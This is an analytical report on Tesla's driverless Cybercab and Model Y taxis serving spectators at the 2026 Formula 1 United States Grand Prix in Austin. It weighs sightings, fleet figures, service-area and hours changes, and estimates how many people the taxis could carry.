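# Tesla's Cybercabs at the 2026 Formula 1 United States Grand Prix in Austin

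## The race weekend, the Cybercab and Tesla's taxi service

From 23 to 25 October 2026, Tesla ran driverless taxis for spectators at the Formula 1 United States Grand Prix in Austin, Texas. It used the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and the Model Y, a family car it also sells to the public. Volunteers who track the fleet logged a record number of Cybercab sightings over the three days, and the trade press called the weekend the fleet's biggest public stress test.

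In this report, a driverless car has nobody on board to drive or supervise it, though staff elsewhere may still help. A sighting is one observation logged by a volunteer, so the same car can be logged many times. A stress test is a trial under a load well above normal, judged by measures such as waiting times, completed rides and failures. Robotaxi, with a capital R, is Tesla's ride-hailing service, while a lower-case robotaxi is any company's driverless taxi. In *Tesla põe frota de robotáxis para transportar público do GP de F1*, an article on the Brazilian site TecStudio, Rockweew (2026) described dozens of Cybercabs and Model Ys carrying fans.

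### The Cybercab

Tesla designed the Cybercab to work only as a driverless taxi. It is a small electric coupe with a bench for two passengers and no steering wheel, pedals, side mirrors or rear window. Its two doors swing upward and have no handles because they open and close by themselves. Tesla moulds the gold colour into the body panels instead of painting them. A 48 kWh battery gives a range of about 293 miles, and the car weighs 3,113 pounds.

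Tesla reckons the Cybercab's two seats are enough for most trips because more than 90% of vehicle miles carry two people or fewer. That figure describes everyday travel, and people may well go to a race in larger groups. Three people going to the Grand Prix together have to order a Model Y or split up.

The Cybercab follows the road using cameras alone, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving software turns their images into steering, braking and acceleration. Cybercabs run version 15 of the software on a modified computer that Tesla does not fit to customers' cars. The name causes confusion because Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving to private owners, who must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Condon (2025), in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*, called the name a misnomer for that reason. Cybercab passengers have no means of controlling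 the car in an emergency, according to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026).

Tesla relies on cameras, while its competitors Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and Amazon's Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that doing without radar and lidar lets the company put taxis on the road faster and more cheaply. He also expects that a software update will one day turn millions of privately owned Teslas into taxis. Cameras work worst when visibility is poor, and ABC News reported that American regulators are investigating what part Tesla's software played in several crashes in fog, sun glare and similar conditions. Those crashes did not involve the Cybercab service, which was only beginning.

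Musk showed the Cybercab to the public in October 2024 at a film studio in Burbank, California, where 20 concept cars drove guests around the lot. Tesla built the first production car at its factory near Austin in February 2026, and regular production followed in April. Tesla (2026) listed the start of Cybercab production among its achievements in its second-quarter update to investors.

### The Robotaxi service in Austin

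Musk said in 2019 that driverless Tesla taxis would be on the road the next year, and he repeated much the same promise in later years. The service began on Sunday 22 June 2025, with 10 or 12 Model Ys and a flat fare of $4.20. Each car carried a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who sat in the front passenger seat to watch the car and intervene. It was unclear how much the monitor could do from that seat, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, or whether Tesla's staff sometimes drove the cars remotely.

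Rides on the first day were short. The service area (or geofence), the mapped zone within which the app accepts pick-ups and drop-offs, covered only part of southern Austin, and two livestreams by Tesla promoters lasted five and three minutes. Tesla released no figures for the day, but Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the programme, posted online a photograph of the command centre in which a screen showed a count of 112 rides. Much of what outsiders know about the service, and about the race weekend, comes from posts by Tesla's staff and admirers.

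In remote assistance, staff look through a car's cameras from a distance and advise or move the car. Condon reported that Tesla monitored the cars remotely from the first day. The electric-car news site Electrek later drew attention to a photograph of the Robotaxi control room that showed steering wheels in the background. The wheels suggest that somebody could steer a car from there, but the photograph does not show how often anybody does.

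The service became driverless in January 2026. On Thursday 22 January, Musk announced that Robotaxi rides had begun in Austin with no safety monitor in the car, and Sriram (2026), in *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without safety monitors in Austin*, reported the announcement for Reuters that day. Levin (2026), in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years. Tesla Finally Started Robotaxi Rides*, also described a service with nobody on board except passengers. Tesla's own count of driverless miles starts on 22 January too. Some accounts differ on the date. A photograph caption in Condon's article calls a car driverless in June 2025, when every car had a Tesla employee in the front, and the headline of Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026), from early June 2026, could suggest that the change came a year after that.

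Claims Journal (2026), in a report from Bloomberg, quoted Elluswamy as saying that only "a few" cars would run without monitors at first, and that their share of the fleet would grow. So for a time, Austin had Robotaxis both with and without monitors. There is no firm date for when the last monitor left, but Tesla North (2026), an enthusiasts' site, wrote in June that Tesla had removed them all "earlier this year".

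According to Quartz (2026), the driverless cars at first served a small part of South Austin, and Tesla expanded the service area in stages, roughly doubling it each time. On 3 June 2026, the company announced that the cars now served the entire Austin metropolitan area, which Tesla North said included the suburbs and the airport. However, Tesla did not add the Grand Prix circuit until October, in time for the race, when it also extended the service's hours to 1 a.m., according to *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (Rockweew, 2026).

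Tesla's driverless fleet had reached a high of 25 vehicles in late April, according to Quartz. Reuters reported in June that Austin officials put the number of Teslas operating in the city at roughly 50, compared with more than 250 Waymos, and that customers sometimes waited over half an hour. Spreading a small fleet over a wider area would probably lengthen waits, because the nearest free car would tend to be farther away.

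Official statewide figures became available at about the same time, when new Texas rules took effect on 28 May. Tesla first registered 42 automated vehicles with the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles and Waymo registered 577, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). These totals include vehicles that don't carry passengers. Tesla's statewide total is lower than the city's count of about 50 for Austin alone. The city and the state counted separately, perhaps on different dates, so it is better not to rely too heavily on any single fleet number.

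Waymo was the obvious company to compare Tesla with, and in Austin it was also a direct competitor. It had offered driverless rides in the Phoenix area since late 2018, more than seven years before Tesla's first, and by January 2026 it was charging for them in Austin too, as Claims Journal noted. A car with an empty driver's seat at the time of the Grand Prix could therefore have been a Waymo or a Tesla.

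Tesla's taxi service reached Dallas and Houston in April and three Florida cities in July. *Tesla adds 45 Cybercabs to its Texas robotaxi fleet* (Alvarez and Juurikas, 2026) reports that Tesla added 45 Cybercabs to the 269 Model Ys on its Texas registration at the end of August. This brought the total to 314 vehicles, more than seven times the number three months earlier.

The Cybercab entered public service on Thursday 3 September 2026, when Tesla sent dozens of the gold cars onto Austin's streets. *Tesla's Cybercab Event Was Pretty Uneventful* (Gastelu, 2026) confirms the date and says customers could now get the car through the existing Robotaxi service. The launch party that evening was invitation-only, but Elluswamy told the guests that "anyone can take rides," according to a Business Insider report cited in Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin*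 (2026). The same day, the federal road-safety regulator opened an audit of Tesla's claim that the car meets national safety standards.

According to an Associated Press report of the launch carried by ABC News, the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker had counted more than 200 driverless Teslas across six cities in Texas and Florida, while Waymo had more than 4,000 driverless cars in 14 cities. Tesla had 314 vehicles registered in Texas alone, well above the number observers had found in service. In a Pew Research Center survey that February, seven in ten American adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. Seven weeks after the launch, when Tesla's registered fleet in Texas had grown to 970, the Grand Prix put the Cybercab in front of a large crowd of out-of-town visitors.

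### The Grand Prix and the rest of the weekend

Formula 1 is the highest international class of single-seater motor racing, and its season is a series of Grands Prix in different countries. The United States Grand Prix has taken place at the Circuit of the Americas (COTA), a purpose-built track southeast of central Austin, since 2012. The race brings thousands of visitors to the city each October, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Lauds Formula 1 As Economic Driver For Texas*. The 2026 race was the fourteenth there, as there was no race in 2020 because of the pandemic.

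The Grand Prix teams practised on Friday 23 October, qualifying on Saturday set the starting order, and the race began at 3 p.m. on Sunday. F1 Academy, a racing series for women, held qualifying on Thursday evening and the first of its three races on Friday evening (O'Connell, 2026, *Scenes From the 2026 Formula 1 Grand Prix at COTA*). This schedule matters to a taxi service because it determines when people travel. On Friday and Saturday, spectators can come and go between sessions, but on Sunday nearly everyone wants to arrive before the race starts and leave once it ends.

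The race itself was a good reason to attend. Kimi Antonelli of Mercedes had his first chance of the season to secure the drivers' championship. He won the race but did not yet secure the title. Cadillac, a new team with an American name, raced in Texas for the first time.

Other events also drew crowds to Austin that weekend. The Texas Longhorns, the University of Texas football team, played on Saturday, and the San Antonio Spurs basketball team was also in town, according to *F1 racing fans pack Circuit of the Americas as Austin wraps up* (Leh, 2026), a report for the local station FOX 7. A Cybercab seen downtown on Saturday might have been carrying a racing fan, a football fan or a resident going to dinner. Unless observers also recorded where passengers were going, a busy weekend for the fleet cannot be attributed to demand from the Grand Prix alone.

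## What was seen during the race weekend

All the first-hand accounts of Tesla's taxis at the Grand Prix date from Sunday afternoon. For Friday, there is only Rockweew's morning report that the circuit had joined the service area. On Saturday, the volunteers recorded 1,250 Cybercab sightings across Austin, but nobody has said how many were near the track. Rockweew writes that Robotaxis took fans to and from the circuit over the weekend, but names no one who saw this on Friday or Saturday.

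Sunday's posts can be put in order because each X post's ID number encodes when it was posted. They run from 1:21 p.m., well before the race, to 5:45 p.m., when people were on their way home. People often post a picture some time after taking it, so the events shown may have happened earlier than these times.

### The line of cars before the race

At 1:21 p.m., X user Ben Steindl posted a photograph of a long line of gold Cybercabs and Model Ys on a road near the circuit. He captioned it "@Tesla @robotaxi is busy for the Austin F1," according to AutoSpies' *Tesla Cybercabs Swarm Austin’s F1 Weekend* (2026), which reprints the opening of a report by the Tesla news site Teslarati.

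This photograph is the best single piece of evidence from the weekend. It shows a long line of Robotaxis close to the track at least an hour and 39 minutes before the 3 p.m. start, and a Cybercab is hard to mistake for anything else. Tesla had clearly sent a number of cars to the race, but it's unclear how many, because neither AutoSpies nor Rockweew counts the cars in the line. Rockweew's "dozens" refers to all the Robotaxis that people saw carrying fans over the weekend.

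It is less clear what the cars were doing. Rockweew describes them as lined up at the roadside waiting for passengers, but at 1:21 p.m. most people would have been travelling towards the track, and few would have wanted a taxi away from it. Perhaps the cars had dropped people off and Tesla was keeping them nearby for the evening. Steindl's photograph may instead show them in slow traffic approaching a drop-off point, with passengers still inside. Or there may have been more cars than customers. Steindl's word "busy" suggests that the cars were working, but an onlooker can't see whether taxis are booked.

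We would need to know whether there were people in the cars and how fast the line was moving to choose between these explanations. Rockweew mentions videos as well as photographs, so someone may have footage that shows this.

A line of taxis can also look as if it could carry more people than it can. Fifty Cybercabs seat 100 people. The 2025 race weekend had an expected attendance of 400,000 over three days, according to CultureMap Austin's *2025 f1 race weekend photos* (2025). That figure probably counts people once for each day they attend, which would mean an average of more than 130,000 a day. If the 2026 crowd was about as large, 50 full Cybercabs would each have had to make about 13 trips to carry 1% of one day's spectators one way.

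At 2:48 p.m., twelve minutes before the start, Ashok Elluswamy reposted Steindl's photograph with the words "Robotaxis as far as the eye can see!" Elluswamy is Tesla's head of AI software, so his post is good evidence that the cars belonged to the Robotaxi service. He was commenting on Steindl's picture and may not have been at the track, so the post does not count as a second sighting. Elluswamy's command-centre photograph from June 2025 showed a ride count, but neither AutoSpies nor Rockweew cites one for the Grand Prix.

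### The journey home

A Grand Prix usually lasts about an hour and a half, so the crowd would have begun to leave at around 4:30 p.m. After the finish, Cybercab Spotter, an account that logs sightings of the cars around Austin, posted that "People are requesting Cybercabs to get home." Rockweew links to a 5:04 p.m. post by the same account. The time roughly fits, but the link follows a passage on Saturday's sightings, so it may be a different post.

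AutoSpies introduces the Cybercab Spotter post with the claim that the fleet "also handled the trip home". The post supports only the conclusion that there was some demand for Cybercabs after the race. It does not establish how many people requested cars, how long they waited or whether they got a ride.

A traffic camera near Austin-Bergstrom International Airport also showed several Cybercabs after the race, while people were going home. Rockweew says the cars were leaving the venue, but the camera was about 7.3 miles from the circuit and can't have shown where they set out. Cars going from the track into the city could well pass the airport, but the airport had been in the service area since June, so the Cybercabs might have been on ordinary airport trips. Rockweew doesn't say whether they had passengers. An empty Cybercab might have been going to pick somebody up or to charge.

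The last item is Steindl's 5:45 p.m. post about his own ride home in a Cybercab. He had watched the post-race show on the car's screen and thought this was much cooler than being stuck in the back of an Uber. If the race took the usual hour and a half and he stayed to the end, the time of his post means he was in a car within about 75 minutes of the finish, which seems reasonable for someone leaving a Grand Prix.

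This was only one ride, and Steindl may have ordered the car early or walked some way from the gates to meet it. The reports don't give the length of his journey or the fare. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a rider going to the Domain, a shopping and office district in north Austin, spent 70 minutes on a 10-minute trip because the Cybercab could not use highways. Neither that trip, which took place in September, nor Steindl's ride is a fair basis for judging the race weekend. Both were reported because somebody found them worth telling, and a ride with an ordinary wait would probably have gone unmentioned.

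### Where the reports came from

Only two of the reports on the taxis at the race are original, those from Teslarati and Drive Tesla Canada, both sites devoted to Tesla news. AutoSpies took its text from Teslarati, and Rockweew credits Drive Tesla Canada. Both original reports rely on the same photograph. Steindl is the source for the line of cars and the ride home, and Elluswamy's post is a repost of Steindl's. The only other sources are one sentence from an account dedicated to spotting Cybercabs and a traffic camera. The camera is the only source that doesn't come from someone with an interest in Tesla, but the reports give the least detail about it.

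None of this is a reason to think the posts are false. People who follow Tesla closely are the most likely to photograph a row of its taxis, and thousands of spectators could easily have contradicted a faked picture of a public road on race day. The problem is how the posts were selected. A site whose readers like Tesla has good reason to share a striking photograph or a happy customer's account, and less reason to look for someone who waited at the gate for an hour and then called an Uber. Rockweew was also reporting from a distance. It based its article for Brazilian readers on another site's report and illustrated it with a stock photograph of a Tesla Model S, which the Robotaxi service does not use.

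Many local journalists were at the track, but no Austin newspaper or broadcaster seems to have reported on how the taxis performed. Leh's FOX 7 report on Sunday evening led with the fans and the other big sporting events in town. *Scenes From the 2026 Formula 1 Grand Prix at COTA*, Matthew Wetzler's photo essay for the magazine Texas Highways, shows drivers, fans and the new amusement rides by the track. CultureMap Austin's *Kimi Antonelli's win + more highlights from the F1 weekend in Austin* (2026) lists what was new at the race: an amusement park, a luxury hospitality building that divided opinion, brand promotions and midday concerts, but not driverless taxis. Perhaps the taxis worked too smoothly to be news, too few people used them for a reporter to notice, or sports and entertainment writers had other things to cover.

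### What is missing

None of the reports gives the number of rides that Tesla completed to or from the circuit on any day. Tesla must have this figure, because a ride-hailing company needs a record of each trip to charge for it. The total could be used to work out what share of the crowd the taxis carried and how many trips each car made. A total for the hours before the race would also help explain Steindl's photograph, by suggesting whether the cars were busy dropping people off or had nothing to do.

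Waiting times are also missing. The spread would be more useful than the average, and the period straight after the race would need separate figures, because a taxi service can have a short average wait across a whole day and still leave people waiting for an hour after the finish. Steindl's 75 minutes is an upper limit for one passenger's wait and includes any time he spent leaving the grandstand.

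A count of completed rides leaves out anyone who found no car available in the app or who cancelled a booking when the car failed to arrive, so the number of cancelled and refused requests matters as much as the number of successful ones. No spectator is known to have reported trying and failing to get a Robotaxi. This is weak evidence that the service met demand, since people do complain online about taxis, but a Tesla news site is much less likely to pick up a fan's complaint than a picture of a long line of gold cars.

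The fares on race day are also unknown. High fares after the race would have sent some people to other forms of transport and shortened the wait for those who stayed. So even if Tesla published short waiting times, it would be hard to tell without the fares whether it had enough cars or had priced out part of the crowd.

Finally, the reports don't cover whether any car stalled, blocked a lane or needed help from Tesla's staff, and they include no comment from the police or the circuit. Someone would almost certainly have posted on X about a gold taxi stuck across the exit road in front of a departing crowd, so a major breakdown at the gates is unlikely. But a passenger might never have mentioned a smaller failure, such as a car stopping for several minutes on a dark road or needing staff to guide it remotely around a traffic cone. The police officers and circuit staff who directed traffic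 on Sunday would be the best independent witnesses to how the cars behaved in heavy traffic.

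## Getting a race crowd to and from the circuit

A Robotaxi was useful to a spectator only if the track lay inside the service area, the app accepted a trip there at the right time of day, and the car could reach a pickup or drop-off point. Tesla had included the track in the service area by the start of the race weekend. There is less evidence about when the app accepted trips to the track, and hardly any about where the cars could stop. Even if all this worked well, a fleet of small taxis could carry only a very small share of a Formula 1 crowd.

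### The track joins the service area

Tesla's June map excluded the circuit, which is at the southeastern edge of the Austin region. Rockweew reported that the October extension added the track, the area around Elroy and Farm to Market Road 812, citing a screenshot of the app that a user named David Moss posted on X. Rockweew dates the post to Tuesday the 22nd, but 22 October was a Thursday, and the post's ID number corresponds to 12:38 a.m. on Friday in Austin, a few hours before the teams' first day of practice. Tesla may have changed the map a little earlier without anyone noticing.

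Tesla's cars may not serve every place inside the area outlined in the app. *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* (Lambert, 2026), published three days after the race, reported that the creator of the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker had found places in downtown Houston that were on Tesla's map but that Tesla would not serve. The app also quoted 40 minutes for a trip of two blocks. Houston has its own map and fleet, so this proves nothing about Austin, but it is a good reason not to assume that a ride is available everywhere inside the outline.

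A larger service area can also mean longer waits, as CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) warned of the June expansion, the fifth since the service began. RobotaxiTracker listed 27 driverless Teslas in Austin on 13 May but only 20 when Tesla expanded the area. Tesla had many more cars by October, but the circuit is still an awkward place to add. Except for a few hours during a Grand Prix, few people there want a taxi, so a car that drops somebody off has a long way to go to its next customer.

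### Which hours the app covered

A banner in Moss's screenshot listed 1 a.m. as the last call and limited late rides to nearby destinations. A search for "cota" brought up two places, the COTALAND amusement park and the COTA Karting track, each about 11 miles away, and the app marked both as blocked.

Rockweew left open whether the late-night limit or a restriction at the track had caused the block. The late-night limit is more likely because at 12:38 a.m., when the post was made, the app was presumably accepting only short trips, and 11 miles was probably too far. In that case, the block would have applied to any destination at that distance and ended when normal service began in the morning. But the circuit may also have asked Tesla to keep its cars away from certain entrances, or Tesla may have extended its service area before arranging anywhere to stop in the new part. A screenshot from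 noon on Sunday would be far more useful than one from the middle of Thursday night. The closest available evidence is Ben Steindl's ride home after the race, which suggests that the app was accepting pick-ups somewhere near the track by Sunday afternoon.

The 1 a.m. closing time was the latest so far, but only by an hour. When the service opened to invited riders in June 2025, it ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Tesla later set an earlier closing time of 10 p.m. in all its cities, which still applied when the Cybercab entered service in September. On 3 October Musk announced that cars in Austin would run until 11 p.m. By 18 October the closing time was midnight again, according to DoNews' *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi运营延至午夜* (2026), a news brief that the site labels as AI-generated. Tesla changed it to 1 a.m. within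 days.

Musk said the service closed early because the cameras could miss animals at night. He wrote that Tesla was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". A camera picks out an object by its contrast with the background, and a grey cat on an unlit road has very little contrast. Potter thought 11 p.m. was about as late as Tesla would risk until it had solved this problem, but Tesla added two more hours in under three weeks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software had improved quickly or the company had become more willing to take the risk.

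Tesla aims to run the cars around the clock, but its target date has slipped from roughly October to as late as December 2026. In early September, Ashok Elluswamy expected 24-hour service in about a month, once Tesla had integrated the next part of version 15 of its software, the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *自駕的士丨特斯拉Robotaxi下月或實現全天候運營*. On Tesla's results call on 21 October, he said the cars would run until 2 a.m. "very soon" and 24 hours a day by the end of 2026, according to Rockweew.

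The later hours made little difference to people going home from the race. The Grand Prix ended at about 4:30 p.m., more than five hours before the old 10 p.m. closing time. The sun set shortly before 7 p.m., so most of the crowd left in daylight and the service avoided its worst conditions when it was busiest. The extra hours helped people going out in the city afterwards more. But someone leaving a downtown bar at 12:30 a.m. for a hotel or campsite near the track would probably have found the destination blocked, as Moss did.

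### Routes without highways

The September trip that took 70 minutes instead of 10 shows how much a limit on routes can delay a passenger. The rider booked a Cybercab from a 99 Ranch Market supermarket to the Domain, both in north Austin. A human driver would have gone straight up the highway. Lambert reported, based on the rider's Reddit post, that the Cybercab first went a long way south through East Austin.

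Other riders in the discussion suggested a likely reason, and the original poster agreed. Tesla's taxis did not use highways such as MoPac or US-183, and riders said the taxis also avoided street-level railway crossings. The Red Line, a commuter railway, lay between the supermarket and the Domain, so the car drove alongside the tracks to a bridge in East Austin, crossed there and came all the way back north. The explanation fits the route well, but Tesla did not confirm it.

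The ride cost $20, which Lambert considered about the market rate. The app showed an estimated price when the rider booked but no estimated journey time. That omission matters more to someone who has to be in a grandstand by 3 p.m. than to someone going shopping, although passengers can end a ride early and call another service.

US-183, one of the highways that the cars avoided, is also one of the main roads from central Austin towards the circuit. If the limit still held on race weekend, a Cybercab from downtown would have had to take smaller roads. The detour might not have been nearly as bad as the one in September, which depended on the location of the railway and its bridges. A car that can't use a highway also may not lose much time if the highway is full of race traffic.

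It is unclear whether the limit still held. On 14 September, Lambert described it as a problem Tesla had yet to solve. But on 23 October, Rockweew wrote that the area Tesla opened in June had included trips on Interstate 35. Perhaps Tesla let some cars use some highways, or the June map may simply have covered land on both sides of the interstate and been misread as including the road itself. Lambert has the better evidence, since a passenger sat through the detour, and none of the reports from the race weekend mentions that Tesla had lifted the limit. It is safer to assume that the Cybercabs still kept to ordinary roads.

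Pictures from a traffic camera near the airport, which show several Cybercabs after the race, could overturn that assumption. US-183 and State Highway 71 both run past the airport, but Rockweew doesn't say which road the camera covers. If it covers the main lanes of either highway, the cars were using highways by 25 October, but if it covers a side road or a junction, the pictures are equally consistent with the old limit.

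### Roads and pick-up points

The roads at the circuit had changed since the previous year. Bobby Epstein, the track's founder and the race's promoter, told reporters in July that road improvements and additional lanes could allow an extra 15,000 to 30,000 people a day, according to Reuters' *Motor racing-U.S. Grand Prix promoter expects record crowd despite new F1 rules* (2026). His remark suggests that traffic, as well as the number of seats, limits attendance.

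Rockweew points out that a driverless Model Y sits in the same traffic as everyone else, though anybody who has tried to leave the circuit's car park will see the appeal of skipping the queue. A passenger in a driverless taxi does avoid having to walk to a parked car and drive it, but whether this saves any time depends on where the taxi can stop.

Large venues often close some of the surrounding roads on event days, run shuttle buses on reserved routes and send ride-hailing cars to a particular lot, which may be a long walk from the gates. No account of Tesla's weekend describes the road closures at the circuit or where its passengers got in. Tesla might have had space in an official lot, or its cars might have picked people up from the side of a public road, as the photographed line of Cybercabs would suggest. The pickup point would matter to someone deciding how to get home, because a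 taxi from a lot with its own exit lane can be quicker than a private car, while one on the open road has to get through the departing crowd before it can collect anybody.

The size of the pick-up point also limits how many cars can leave each hour. Suppose each car takes two minutes to pull in, let its passengers find it and board, and pull out. One bay can then handle 30 cars an hour. A service needs at least four bays to send off 100 cars an hour, and 16 to send off 463, the number of Cybercabs registered in Texas at the time. If a passenger can't find the right car among dozens of identical gold ones, the bay stays occupied and the next car has to wait. A long line of taxis near a venue can therefore mean that there are too few bays, in which case adding more cars would only make the line longer.

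### How many people the cars could carry

A simple formula gives the number of people that a fleet can take away from the track, as long as there is enough room to load:

people per hour = cars × riders per trip × 60 ÷ minutes per round trip

The round trip includes picking people up, driving them into the city, letting them out and driving back. After a race almost everyone is going the same way, so in the formula the cars return empty.

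The number of Cybercabs that served the track and their journey times are not public, so this estimate relies on assumptions. With a reasonable starting assumption of 100 Cybercabs, an average of 1.5 riders and a 60-minute round trip, the service would carry 150 people an hour. With the same round trip, all 463 registered Cybercabs could carry at most 926 people an hour with both seats full.

Sixty minutes for a round trip is a fairly generous assumption for Tesla. The attractions at the track were about 11 miles from wherever Moss made the search, so a round trip is about 22 miles. A car would have to average about 22 miles an hour to finish in an hour without stopping. If it spent five minutes loading and another five unloading, it would have to average more than 26 miles an hour for the rest of the trip, on roads that tens of thousands of people are trying to use at once. The results for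 other round-trip times follow.

| Minutes per round trip | 100 Cybercabs, 1.5 riders each | 463 Cybercabs, 2 riders each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (empty roads) | 300 people an hour | 1,852 people an hour |
| 60 | 150 | 926 |
| 90 | 100 | 617 |
| 120 (heavy congestion) | 75 | 463 |

Congestion therefore reduces capacity, just as losing cars would. If the round trip doubles from one hour to two, Tesla needs twice as many cars to carry the same number of people an hour. If the highway limit added ten minutes in each direction to a one-hour round trip, the 100 cars would carry about 113 people an hour instead of 150.

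Tesla could not have reached the higher figure, 926. The 463 Cybercabs were registered for the whole of Texas, and some may not have been in service. Some passengers would have ridden alone, and people going to the city's other sporting events would have wanted taxis too. Charging would hardly have mattered, because a Cybercab with a range of about 293 miles could make 13 round trips of 22 miles before it ran out, which is more than it could fit into an afternoon.

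The same register listed 507 Model Ys, according to Rockweew. If each took four passengers, they would have carried 2,028 people an hour, more than twice as many as the Cybercabs, bringing the combined total to 2,954. That would have required Tesla to send every taxi it had in Texas to the circuit and fill every seat.

An hourly rate doesn't show how uneven the demand is. If the 100 cars are all waiting at the gate when the race ends and 500 people want a ride, the cars take 150 people straight away, another 150 when they return an hour later, and 150 more an hour after that. The last 50 leave three hours after the finish. Cars that are already waiting, like those in Steindl's photograph, help only with the first load.

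These numbers are small beside the crowd. Reports of the weekend give only forecasts of the 2026 attendance. Reuters put the 2025 attendance at more than 400,000, a sell-out, and Epstein said in July that sales for 2026 were on pace for a record. If the new lanes brought in the extra 15,000 to 30,000 people on each of the three main days, the total would be between 445,000 and 490,000. Brunner (2026), in *Gross, grösser, Texas*, a history of the circuit for the motorsport site Speedweek, gives more than 500,000 for 2026, almost double the 265,000 who came to the first race there in 2012. But the article appeared on Friday afternoon, Austin time, with two days still to come, so the figure can't be a count of actual attendance.

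It is also unclear how many days such a total would cover. The circuit added a $20 Thursday preview day in 2026, according to CultureMap Austin's *Austin's COTA expands F1 U.S. Grand Prix weekend with $20 preview day* (2026). Half a million people would average 125,000 a day over four days, or about 167,000 over three. The preview day was probably much quieter than race day. A fair rough guess for Sunday's crowd is 150,000.

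In the first three hours after the finish, the 100 Cybercabs would take 450 people home, or 0.3% of that crowd. All 463 Cybercabs, full on every trip, would take 2,778 people, just under 2%. Even if every Tesla taxi registered in Texas took part with every seat full, which is impossible, they would carry about 8,900 people, or 6%. If the inputs were wrong by a factor of two, the taxis would still carry only a small share of the spectators. Epstein's low estimate for the new lanes is 15,000 people a day, more than five times what the whole Cybercab fleet could move in those three hours.

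Buses can carry far more people on the same road. A bus with 50 passengers and an hour's round trip carries 50 people an hour, so three buses match the 100 Cybercabs and 19 match all 463 with both seats full. Taking 15,000 people, a tenth of the Sunday crowd, away in three hours would require 100 buses or 2,500 Cybercabs with two people in each. Dedicated bus lanes would increase the buses' advantage by shortening their round trips. A taxi can take people to their own front door, which a shuttle can't, and that may well be worth the fare for a few hundred spectators.

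Taxis may even add to the traffic at the gates. A family that drives to the race makes one trip in and one trip out, and parks in a field during the race. A taxi carrying the same family makes four trips, because it also leaves empty after dropping them off and returns empty to pick them up. This saves one parking space but doubles the traffic on the circuit's roads. Tesla can avoid the empty trips by keeping its cars near the track during the race, but then they need parking too and can't serve riders in the city.

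## Sightings, registered cars and cars in service

Tesla's registered fleet consists of the 463 Cybercabs on the Texas register. Its in-service fleet consists of the cars taking passengers at a given time, and the size of this fleet is what matters to someone waiting for a ride outside a racetrack. The volunteers' sightings provide a third count.

The numbers of sightings, registered cars and cars in service can differ widely. A Cybercab that passes ten volunteers in an afternoon adds ten sightings, but it is one registered car and one car in service. Fifty registered Cybercabs in a parking lot are not in service, and they add sightings only if a volunteer walks past. A Cybercab on a test drive from Tesla's factory near Austin can produce several sightings without carrying any passengers.

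### Saturday's 1,250 sightings

On Saturday 24 October, the day of qualifying, volunteers logged 1,250 Cybercab sightings around Austin, 93% of them with nobody in the driver's seat. Rockweew reports both figures and calls the count unofficial. A post by Cybercab Spotter comes right after the figures in the article, so that account is probably the source.

It is hard to check whether this was a record, because Rockweew doesn't call it one and gives no earlier figure, and no previous daily high seems to be public. A record for the whole weekend is just as hard to confirm, because there is no published total for Friday or Sunday. Cybercab Spotter may well have daily totals in which 1,250 is the highest, but the Cybercab had been in public service for only seven weeks, so a record would be much less impressive than one over several years.

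It is also unclear how the volunteers work. RobotaxiTracker has the best-documented system, and its *Methodology*, last updated in April 2026, describes the process. A volunteer submits the car's licence plate, at least one photograph and the service area. Administrators check the plate and photograph, look for duplicates and then add the car to the database. If the car is already listed, a new sighting can only change the dates it was first or last seen. The site warns that the resulting list of individual cars may fall well short of the full fleet.

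Cybercab Spotter may use a looser method. Over a 12-hour day, 1,250 sightings works out at one every 35 seconds, and checking a photograph and a plate for each would take several people. The Cybercabs look identical, but the volunteers could tell them apart by their plates, which Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* tells passengers to check against the app before they get in. It's unclear whether the volunteers wrote down the plates on Saturday, and nobody has published a count of the different cars they saw.

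### An empty driver's seat in a car without one

The Cybercab in public service has no driver's seat, and a passenger may sit on the left side of its bench, where the driver of an ordinary American car sits. If the volunteers meant the left side of the bench, they saw somebody there in 7% of sightings, or about 88 times.

Those people may have been passengers. If so, and if people riding alone sat on the left half the time, then the share of sightings that were of occupied cars was between 7% (if everyone rode in pairs) and 14% (if everyone rode alone). That would be surprisingly low on one of the busiest Saturdays of Austin's year. But people riding alone may prefer the right, which is nearer the kerb, and the volunteers may have logged many parked cars.

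The 7% has another possible explanation. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab fleet grows in Austin ahead of launch event* (2026) mentions that some early Cybercabs had temporary driver controls so that Tesla could collect data. A person sitting on the left in one of those cars would have been a Tesla employee at a steering wheel. Volunteers who had watched the test cars for months would have had good reason to note whether anyone was driving, and they may have kept the category after the taxi service began. In that case, "nobody in the driver's seat" would mean nobody was driving, whether or not the car had passengers.

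The conclusions that the 93% supports therefore depend on what the volunteers were recording. It isn't the share of Cybercab taxis that were driverless, because a car with a passenger on the left is still driverless. It also isn't the share of cars that were empty, because a passenger on the right would not have counted. Window reflections and darkness would have caused errors in both directions.

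### Why a record was likely anyway

The number of sightings depends on how many cars are on the road and how often volunteers see each one. Texas had 158 registered Cybercabs on 2 October and 463 by the race weekend, almost three times as many. If the number on the road grew at the same rate and volunteers saw each car as often as before, daily sightings would have nearly tripled even without the Grand Prix. A daily count of 427 at the start of October would then be equivalent to about 1,250 on the day of qualifying.

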